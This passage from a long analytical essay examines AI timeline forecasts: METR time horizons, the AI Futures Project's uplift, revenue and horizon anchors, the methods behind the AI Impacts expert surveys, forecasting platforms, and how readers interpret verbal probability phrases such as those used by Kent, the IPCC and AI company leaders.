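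The change to the doubling time is better supported than the change to the target. METR's measurements bear directly on the doubling time, while the one-year target is a guess about what those measurements mean. The target fell by a factor of three because one model performed well, which brings the forecast forward by about six months in the table's steady case.

#### Which tasks?

A time horizon also depends on the tasks used to measure it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the horizons implied by a model's benchmark scores with those OpenAI and Google reported for real work inside their companies. Naam reports that at 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months.

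Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates the gap for randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies at only a factor of two or three, and does not forecast rapid growth in it. Redwood mainly uses a 50% success rate rather than 80%, which may explain part of the disagreement. It also found a gap in the other direction. AI systems' horizons seemed to be about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of four.

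So the same AI system can have horizons that differ by a factor of 50 or more. This is less of a problem for estimating a trend than for setting a target, because a constant ratio between the horizons leaves the doubling time unchanged. But an Automated Coder has to handle messy tasks as well as easily checked ones, and METR's curve alone doesn't show when an AI system will be able to do both. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the capabilities that matter for AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

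### Three anchors in August 2026

In the summer of 2026, the group added coding uplift and company revenue as anchors for setting the requirement. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) introduce them in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and call the reliance on time horizon a "huge" weakness for the two reasons above.

#### Coding uplift

*Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity that grows is uplift minus 1. If it doubles every T months, then

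months until an Automated Coder = T × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2, that it would be 20 when the Automated Coder arrives, and that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Uplift minus 1 must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder's arrival in about May 2028.

Changing one number at a time gives these dates:

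| Change | Doublings | Arrival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | 4.2 | Early 2030 |
| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | 8.9 | April 2030 |

The target uplift has little effect on the forecast because the formula takes its logarithm. Raising it from 20 to 32 delays the forecast arrival by less than four months, whereas raising the target horizon from one working year to 130 delayed it by 28 months in the steady case. This insensitivity to the target is the main attraction of uplift as an anchor. The doubling time matters much more, since it multiplies everything else. Today's uplift also matters a lot if it is close to 1, because a small difference in the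 measured speed-up then makes a large proportional difference to uplift minus 1.

These are also the two numbers with the poorest data. An experiment by METR found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an internal survey in April 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 4. Kokotajlo uses 2, which is between these results, and treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound.

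Kokotajlo's doubling time starts from two Anthropic surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. He lengthened it to five months partly out of deference to Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought growth was slower.

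Lifland and colleagues accept that employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, and correctly reply that a constant bias wouldn't create a trend. But the two surveys had different respondents and summarised their answers differently. The 1.25 is a median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the 4 is a geometric average from the other survey. The bias could easily have changed between them, and two points aren't enough to tell whether it did.

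The full model uses uplift less directly. Its coding part has three free settings: today's uplift, the shape of the S-curve, and the capability level at which AI can do every coding task. With the other two anchors, the forecaster sets the capability level directly. With uplift, the forecaster enters the current doubling time, and the model calculates the level that fits. The median uplift at that level is 32, but the simple version uses 20 because the full model ignores that AI may do some coding tasks less efficiently than people. The full model also lets the doubling time shorten as the Automated Coder approaches, and lets AI's help speed up the growth of effective compute.

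#### Revenue

The revenue anchor is based on an estimate of how much money the leading AI developer would be making when it first had an Automated Coder. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project had tried a cruder version, which extrapolated the leading AI companies' revenue. That revenue was around $20 billion a year and growing by a factor of 4.1 annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031. The group found this a little silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology industry has levelled off, but gave it some weight.

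The August version ties revenue to capability instead of the date. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The top score was 161 and rising by 15 points a year, and each 15-point gain had coincided with a tenfold increase in revenue. In the model, if data-centre construction slows, the index rises more slowly, and so does revenue.

Revenue is easier to measure than uplift, but it has less to do with coding. It also depends on prices, profit margins and how much of a company's computing power serves customers. Lifland and colleagues expected revenue growth to slow and used median estimates of fivefold to sevenfold annual growth instead of tenfold. If, hypothetically, an Automated Coder arrived when revenue reached a hundred times today's level, that would take two years with tenfold annual growth and just under three with fivefold growth.

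#### The results

Each forecaster runs the model with each anchor, and the model averages the three distributions using weights the forecaster chooses. All three forecasters favour uplift. The AI Futures Project's reasons are that the uplift implied by an Automated Coder is clearer than the implied revenue or time horizon, and that uplift minus 1 seems to grow more nearly exponentially with effective compute than time horizon does. Time horizon has the advantage that METR can measure it.

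After some adjustments by judgement, the forecasts for the Automated Coder were:

| | 10% chance by | 50% by | 90% by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters nearly agree on how soon transformative AI could arrive. The dates by which they give it a 10% chance of arriving are five months apart, but their 90% dates are 40 years apart. They all use the same program and anchors, so the disagreement over the 90% dates comes from the values they enter and their final adjustments.

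### How this differs from Cotra's mixture

The calculation is much like Cotra's, but the weights mean different things. Cotra's weights are the probabilities of rival hypotheses. Uplift, revenue and time horizon could all turn out to be accurate anchors, because the company that builds an Automated Coder will have some level of each on the day it arrives. A 50% weight on uplift would reflect how much a forecaster trusts that anchor, which makes the anchors more like repeated measurements.

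Roodman's objection to averaging is therefore stronger here than it was against Cotra. But averaging is still safer than multiplying, because the three anchors aren't independent. They share a forecast of how effective compute will grow, so if investment in data centres collapsed, all three would give dates that are too early. The same person also chooses the inputs for each.

A mixture also keeps the long tail of its weakest anchor. Suppose a forecaster gives time horizon a weight of 20%, and the model with this anchor gives a 50% chance of no Automated Coder before 2045. The mixture then gives at least a 10% chance of that outcome, whatever the other anchors imply.

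Cotra's anchors are much further apart than Kokotajlo's. In the simplified calculation, the median compute requirements of her anchors become affordable anywhere from 2029 to 2077, so her forecast depends a good deal on the weights. Kokotajlo's three anchors all gave him nearly the same date, so reweighting them would barely change his median. His forecast depends far more on the inputs to each anchor, especially the doubling times.

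Newer anchors also go out of date faster. A new model or another employee survey changes the uplift anchor within months, while an older anchor such as the number of synapses in the brain stays fixed. Forecasters can therefore catch errors early, but their forecasts can also move a long way in a few months.

### The update of November 2026

METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to the company's internal evidence. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, because 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7.

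Speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7 takes much more than a 1.7-fold increase in staff productivity, because research also needs computing power for experiments, and faster staff don't create more of it. If staff and experiments contributed equally, for example, the staff would have to work nearly three times as fast (1.7² ≈ 2.9).

Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, the August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

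The authors turned to a later milestone, the *Superhuman AI Researcher*. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They estimated its date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- |
| August model, keeping only the runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November | February 2027 |
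| Straight-line extrapolation of *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much each point of capability adds to the speed-up | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching this milestone before 2029. Now all the authors thought it would probably come in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

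The top row warrants the most caution because fewer than one run in 25 matches what has happened, even with the most favourable inputs. Discarding the other runs is a proper use of Bayes' rule if the model is sound, but such a low match rate is also evidence that something in the model is wrong. The authors looked for the fault and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

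The figure of 1.7 is uncertain. With METR's range of 1.3 to 3, and AI still responsible for 80%, the same conversion gives 1.2 to 2.4. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that more computing power for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. If AI accounted for half of the acceleration, the factor would be 1.4. Before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't do much to narrow the range.

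The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but thought some people were overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### From a coding milestone to transformative AI

Kokotajlo's November 2027 forecast is for an Automated Coder, while Cotra's 2050 forecast is for a transformed economy, which an Automated Coder might not bring about. The 22-year gap between them therefore doesn't show that the newer anchors brought the forecast for transformative AI forward by that much.

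The milestone in the AI Futures Model closest to Cotra's is *Top-Expert-Dominating AI*, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model gets there from an Automated Coder through the feedback loop, in which AI takes over the coding, then gets better at choosing experiments, and each improvement speeds up the next. A revision in August slowed this loop somewhat, because the model had treated a better algorithm as useful at once, when a developer first has to train a new AI with it. However, the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips, which would speed up progress.

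None of the three anchors measures this last step, because uplift and time horizon are about software and revenue is only a rough guide to what AI can do in other fields. In November Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research, while people who expect a long wait have usually been sceptical about the step after that. These sceptics think AI will need data from other fields that automated researchers can't produce inside an AI company.

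This is a good objection to the forecast for 2027, and it would hold even if METR's estimate were exactly right. The missing data would matter less if an AI that is superb at AI research could learn law or chemistry from far fewer examples than today's models need. That may be possible, but it is an assumption, much like Cotra's assumptions about horizon length, and faster coding at Anthropic doesn't test it.

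## How much do survey answers depend on how the question is put?

Surveys collect the views of many more people than the models in the earlier sections, which each reflect the views of a few. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which questioned AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 people. Those answers produced the dates given earlier, 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that can take over every occupation. The 2047 figure combines the answers of two groups that were asked the same question in different formats and gave dates 17 years apart.

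### From three answers to a curve

AI Impacts doesn't ask anybody to draw a probability distribution. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for instance a 10% chance within 6 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 47. The analysts then fit a curve from the *gamma* family, whose density is

p(t) ∝ t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

Here t is the number of years from now, k sets how slowly the probability builds up at first, and θ stretches the curve along the time axis. With k = 2 and θ = 12 years, the curve passes almost exactly through the three answers above. Two parameters can't fit every set of three answers, though. If the person had said 6, 20 and 200 years, no choice of k and θ would match all three.

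Fitting a curve to survey answers also produces dates that respondents never gave. Someone who gives a 10% chance within 10 years, 19% within 20 and 34% within 40 is assigned a 50% date 66 years away, though they gave no probability for anything beyond 40 years. Every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, so it can't represent a person who thinks there is a one in five chance that the milestone will never arrive.

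The analysts then average the curves, which gives a mixture like Cotra's, with people in place of hypotheses and an equal weight on each. Suppose three people have curves of the same shape as the example, with medians of 10, 25 and 100 years. The averaged curve reaches 50% after about 25 years, although the average of the three medians is 45. It reaches 10% in under 6 years and 90% in about 145, whereas the middle person's curve reaches those levels in 8 and 58 years.

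The averaged curve is much wider than a typical respondent's, and its early end depends heavily on the people who expect the milestone soonest. In the 2023 survey, the averaged curve gave a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2027. A minority with very early dates could have produced most of that 10%, so the typical researcher may have given a lower chance.

Different ways of combining the same answers can give very different dates. In *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when a single, broadly capable system could do 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. The dates by which respondents saw a 50% chance of this had a mean of 106 years away and a median of 50. Taking the median of the fitted curves, their preferred method, gave 56 years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022),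 which covers a 2019 survey of 289 machine learning researchers, gives 2060 as its main date for human-level machine intelligence and reports that the date varied somewhat with the method.

### Results from four surveys

AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical over the years. These are the dates by which the averaged curves reached 50%:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
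| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) is the source of the 2016 date for occupations, which it put 122 years away. The date for tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the fourteen months that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The date for occupations moved 26 years later and then 48 years earlier, so it is hard to treat as a stable measurement.

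The 2023 survey also covered 39 narrower tasks, with about 250 estimates for each. Respondents expected AI to manage all but a few of them within ten years. They put wiring a new house 17 years away and solving a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, 27 years away.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and released the results in September 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that more than 1,000 researchers took part, and that their median date for AI solving a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. That was about 30 years after the survey, so a further year of progress had not made the milestone look any closer.

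### "By what year?" and "how likely by then?"

AI Impacts asks its questions about dates in two formats, and each person gets only one format for the whole survey. In the *fixed-probabilities* format, people say how many years it will take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the *fixed-years* format, they say how likely the milestone is within 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines that outperform people at every task, the last figure is 40 years instead of 50, because an early survey used 40 by mistake and AI Impacts has kept it for consistency.

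Someone with a settled view should produce the same curve in either format. But in 2023, the 50% date for AI doing every task was about 2040 in the fixed-probabilities format and about 2057 in the fixed-years format. Earlier surveys found a gap in the same direction. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, and their published date of 2047 falls between them.

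They don't explain this gap, but a few things could contribute to it. People asked when the chance will reach 50% may pick a round number like 20 years, while those asked for the chance within the next 10 years can enter 5% without much thought. A few such low answers make the fitted 50% date much later. In the fixed-years format that date is often extrapolated, as in the example of 66 years, so the curve-fitting may account for some of the gap.

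People can also answer the two kinds of question inconsistently. In the 2018 conference survey, the median respondent expected AI to be able to do 60% of paid tasks in ten years, but the median date for even odds of AI doing 50% of them was also ten years away.

The shift toward earlier dates is more trustworthy than the dates themselves. In 2022, the combined forecast was that AI would be able to do every task in 37 years. A year later, even the question format that yields later dates gave 34 years. The 2023 survey invited researchers from four more publication venues, but their answers were very similar to those of researchers from the original two.

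### Tasks and occupations

The 69-year gap between the two milestones is harder to explain. Both require machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people, and both exclude work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts also assigned people to the questions at random, 1,714 to tasks and 774 to occupations, so the gap can't come from having asked different sorts of researchers. The gap exceeded 60 years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

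Grace and colleagues suggest several possible causes. One is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. This might matter more than it seems, because the curves are so flat in later decades. If, say, the curve for tasks stood at 75% in 2116, a one in three chance of a disruption that permanently ended progress would lower it to 50%. But a typical respondent would have to be very pessimistic about the future of science to think such a disruption that likely.

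Another explanation is that people may picture physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. Respondents' answers count against this. Before giving a date for full automation, they named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and they most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences.

Naming an especially difficult occupation may have affected people's answers. Those asked about occupations gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then thought of an especially difficult job, before giving a date for all occupations. Those asked about tasks had no such list and may not have thought about the hardest cases at all. In the 2018 survey, the median date for AI systems that could collectively do 90% of paid tasks was 25 years away, while the median for 99% was 50 years away,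 which suggests that the hardest cases matter a lot.

Some respondents may also have answered about adoption despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues misread the question this way in their RAND review for policymakers, where they describe full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. Somebody hurrying through a survey could make the same mistake.

AI Impacts could test these explanations by adding the assumption about science to both questions, or by dropping the list of jobs. Until somebody does, the simplest reading is that many respondents had no firm view of either date and worked one out from whatever the question brought to mind. Cotra noticed a similar contradiction in the 2016 results, where respondents expected machines to take over AI research around 2104, more than forty years after they expected machines to be able to do every task.

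Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pools the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, which gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The published curve for tasks alone reaches 50% by 2047. Pooling is reasonable if the two questions are about the same event, but the result depends on how many people happened to get each wording and how much weight the analyst gives each.

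### Who answers

In 2023 AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and found working email addresses for 18,459 of them. It offered each person $50 and sent several reminders, and about 15% replied.

A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of the results, objected that too few people had responded. Another replied that the response rate didn't seriously undermine the main conclusions. In AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ*, Katja Grace points out that surveys sent to more than 20,000 people typically get a response rate of about 10%, and that a recent survey that recruited AI researchers in a similar way got 4%.

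A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. The invitation described the topic vaguely as the future of AI progress, to give people with strong opinions about AI risk less reason to select themselves. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also checked how participation varied between groups in the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely as average to reply, and their forecasts of when machines would outperform people at every task were 11 years earlier than everyone else's. If they made up 40% of those invited, for example, correcting for their lower response rate would bring the overall forecast forward by less than a year.

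That is much smaller than the effects of wording. A bias that doesn't follow nationality or gender would be harder to detect. In the strongest check in the *FAQ*, people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of human extinction as the whole group. This is good evidence about the extinction figure, but it doesn't test the dates.

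Who is invited probably affects a survey's results more than who replies. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee found that people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at two mainstream AI conferences. In the 2016 survey, Asian respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while North Americans expected it in 74.

### What respondents leave unsaid

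AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) takes about a quarter of an hour and covers much more than dates. A respondent gives a forecast by entering three numbers. Someone who typed "20 years" may have extrapolated a trend in computing power, remembered a colleague's guess or picked a number that sounded sensible, and the data don't show which. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone can fit different curves or combine them differently. But nobody can work out what a respondent's forecast would be if chips stopped getting cheaper, as they can with Cotra's.

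The survey asked some people how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much of various inputs, such as funding, training data or researchers' effort. Opinions varied widely, and so many people answered 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question. Respondents also seem unaware of how much they disagree. Of those asked, 44% thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when machines would outperform people at every task, and only 10% thought they disagreed a lot.

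Grace doesn't claim that the forecasts are very reliable. AI Impacts argues in the *FAQ* that they are worth collecting because every AI policy already rests on somebody's guess about the future, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. This is a fair defence of running the surveys, but it doesn't support choosing 2047 over 2040 or 2057.

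### Forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities for future events, deal with some of these problems. Each question has *resolution criteria*, which define in advance what counts as the event happening, and people can change their forecasts at any time. According to Sarma and colleagues, by 2025 Metaculus forecasts for AGI had moved from about 50 years away to about five, even on questions that require robotics abilities.

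Expert panels can use the same kind of question. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would succeed 80% of the time on METR's software tasks that take people at least eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median dates of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The question leaves little room to confuse feasibility with adoption, but the answers can become outdated within weeks. METR published a result for a new Anthropic model on 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, and some people may have answered before they could see it. On a forecasting platform, they could have revised their forecasts that day.

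Precise criteria can also exclude events that most people would think relevant. The institute asked its panel when a government would restrict the release of an AI system, and the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that the order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. A platform's date for AGI has the same limitation, because it is a forecast of when some AI system will pass a particular list of tests.

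## What does a probability put in words tell a reader?

Survey respondents and users of forecasting platforms give numbers. Company leaders and official bodies more often write that powerful AI is "plausible" or has "a decent chance" of arriving by some year, and leave readers to work out the odds. American intelligence analysts found in 1951 that readers can badly misjudge the odds such phrases are meant to convey.

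### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies concluded that an attack by the Soviet bloc on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a State Department planner asked him a few days later what odds they had in mind. Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the text, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The planner was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members and found that, although they had all agreed to the wording, their odds ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

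Ten years later, vague wording may have contributed to a military disaster. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) recounts that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a group of Cuban exiles about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro, but told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this meant "not too good". Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable, and he authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion.

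After the Yugoslav estimate, Kent and his colleague Max Foster tried to give such phrases fixed meanings. They first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but their evidence was never good enough for such fine distinctions. So they started again from the numbers and settled on five levels:

| Phrase | Probability | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost certain | 93% | 87% to 99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63% to 87% |
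| Chances about even | 50% | 40% to 60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20% to 40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 2% to 12% |

The scale has no phrase for probabilities between 12% and 20%, such as a 15% chance of transformative AI within five years. Kent also noticed that a 30% chance of something important deserves a lot of attention, but readers will probably dismiss it if an analyst calls it "improbable".

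Kent kept "possible" off the scale and reserved it for important things that were neither certain nor ruled out, and whose odds nobody could estimate. He treated "may", "might" and "could" as synonyms. Readers who saw "possible" would know to make contingency plans, provided analysts didn't use it so often that people stopped noticing. He also banned adding modifiers to it, so analysts couldn't write "serious possibility".

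The agencies never formally adopted the scale. Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought he was giving language a bogus precision. They also argued that many readers would miss the exact meaning however carefully the writer chose the word, and Kent found this hard to answer.

### How people read the words

The best evidence on this comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, has an official scale much like Kent's. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

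Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers interpret phrases such as "very likely" as the panel's official scale defines them. They showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the intended probability, and the lowest and highest values they thought consistent with the sentence. One group saw only the sentences, and a second could also consult the official scale at any time. The other two groups saw a numerical range next to each phrase, such as "very likely (greater than 90%)", with narrower ranges for one group than for the other.

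When the text gave no numbers, a quarter of readers' interpretations of "very likely" were below 70%. Access to the official scale helped only a little. Among people who could look it up, 6% gave a range for "very likely" entirely above 90%, compared with 3% of those who couldn't. This test is strict, since a range of 88% to 95% would fail it, but the results still suggest that many readers don't adopt the official meaning even when they can look it up.

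Numbers in the sentence itself worked better:

| Phrase | Official meaning | Median reading, words only | Median reading, words and numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

The bottom two rows are less reliable than the top two. To get enough sentences with negative phrases, Budescu and colleagues rewrote four of the originals, and some became double negatives, such as "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". The grammar may have confused people, rather than the probability. But other research has also found wide disagreement about negative phrases. Juanchich (2020) notes that some people take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others a 50% chance.

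Budescu later repeated the experiment with more than 11,000 people in 24 countries. According to Fordham University, where he works, the vast majority read "very likely" as around 70%. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of people understood the phrases as the panel intended, and that only 40% did even when they also saw numbers.

In both experiments people moved their answers towards 50%. If they interpret AI forecasts the same way, they will take a strong warning as a moderate one and a remote chance as a fairly serious one.

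### What rounding costs

A phrase loses information even when the reader knows exactly what it means, because it covers a range of probabilities. Friedman and colleagues measured this loss using 888,328 forecasts of world events, which 1,832 people made in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category and checked how much less accurate the forecasts became. With three categories, for example, every forecast from 67% to 100% became 83.3%.

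They measured error with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives a 98% chance to something that then happens, the error is 0.02² = 0.0004. Rounding to only two categories, "probably" and "probably not", changes the forecast to 75% and the error to 0.25² = 0.0625, about 156 times as large. Rounding would have reduced the error if the event hadn't happened, but that is rare when a good forecaster says 98%.

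The increase in error on a typical question was:

| Categories | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven, as defined in US intelligence guidelines | 1% | 2% |
| Seven of equal width | 1% | 10% |
| Three, like "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence | 7% | 55% |
| Two, like "we believe" and "we doubt" | 22% | 142% |

So a good seven-phrase scale loses very little accuracy, and the serious losses come from cruder language. The superforecasters' percentage losses are large partly because their errors were so small to begin with. Even so, the average superforecaster could meaningfully distinguish about eleven levels of probability. An hour of training in probability improved this ability, while education and skill with numbers made hardly any difference. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that precision helped most with very rare events. This matters for early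 dates in AI forecasts, where the difference between 1% and 10% could decide whether a government prepares.

The calculation assumes that every reader converts a phrase into exactly the right number. Budescu's experiments show that they don't, so words probably lose more in practice than the table suggests. On the other hand, words may lose less in long-range forecasts about AI. People made the forecasts used here an average of 76 days before the question closed, and nobody has shown that forecasters can tell a 30% chance from a 40% chance when asked about AI ten years ahead.

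### Three statements about AI

Recent statements about AI are mostly cruder than a seven-phrase scale. Google DeepMind's safety paper of 2025 called powerful AI by 2030 "plausible". In January 2026 the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, discussed when "powerful AI" might arrive. The International AI Safety Report followed in February, written by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. This is what the statements amount to:

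| Statement | Event | By when | Odds | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google DeepMind: "plausible" | Developers build powerful AI | 2030 | None given | Almost nothing |
| Amodei: "decent chance" | AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, able to work alone for weeks | About January 2028 | Perhaps 20% to 60% | Not much, since a miss would be unsurprising |
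| Amodei: "very strong chance" | The same | "The next few" years, so perhaps 2029 to 2031 | Perhaps 75% to 95% | No such AI by early 2031 |
| Bengio and colleagues: "plausible" | Progress slows, continues or speeds up | 2030 | None given | No likely outcome |

The odds for Amodei are guesses at what most readers would understand, since he gives no numbers.

Google DeepMind used "plausible" much as Kent wanted analysts to use "possible". Calling powerful AI by 2030 plausible was enough to justify the paper's focus on safety measures that developers can adopt quickly, but readers learn very little from it about how likely powerful AI is by then.

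Amodei defines the event unusually clearly, specifying what the AI can do, what tools it has, how long it can work alone and roughly how fast it runs. Parts of the definition still require judgment. He also expects this AI to write "extremely good novels", and people would disagree about whether an AI that made great discoveries but wrote mediocre fiction met the definition.

Amodei's odds are harder to determine. He writes that powerful AI could be one to two years away but could also be "considerably further out", and Kent's scale assigns no odds to "could". He also sees "a strong chance it could be very soon", which combines a probability with a possibility. Kent objected to similar doubling, as in "we believe it likely", because taken literally the two probabilities would multiply, and 75% of 75% is about 56%. Near the start of the essay, Amodei says that nothing in it is "intended to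 communicate certainty or even likelihood". He is mainly talking about the risks he describes later, but his first example of how he could be wrong is that AI might advance more slowly than he imagines.

His clearest commitment is to "a very strong chance it comes in the next few" years. If no such AI exists by 2031, the forecast will have been bad, but how bad depends on the probability he had in mind. The Brier error would be 0.56 if he meant 75% and 0.90 if he meant 95%. He could also say that "a few" meant six or seven years.

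Amodei makes an even stronger claim. He writes that if the exponential improvement in AI continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything. This implies a probability close to 100%, given that condition. But he doesn't define which measure has to keep growing exponentially, so if AI falls short, he could reply that the exponential must have stopped.

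Hedges also get lost when other people repeat a forecast. Semafor opened its summary of the essay by saying that powerful AI "could be two years away", leaving out both Amodei's warning that it might take much longer and his more confident claim about the next few years. In the summary of their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues write that some leaders of top AI laboratories "place" AGI one to four years away. Readers can't tell whether those leaders think AGI is probable in that time or only possible.

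The International AI Safety Report is the least committal of the three. In its executive summary, Bengio and colleagues write that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Those possibilities cover almost every outcome, but the sentence carries a little information because presumably none of the three is negligible. If each has at least a 10% chance, for instance, none can have more than 80%. The report also gives possible causes, such as shortages of data or energy for a slowdown and AI speeding up AI research for an acceleration.

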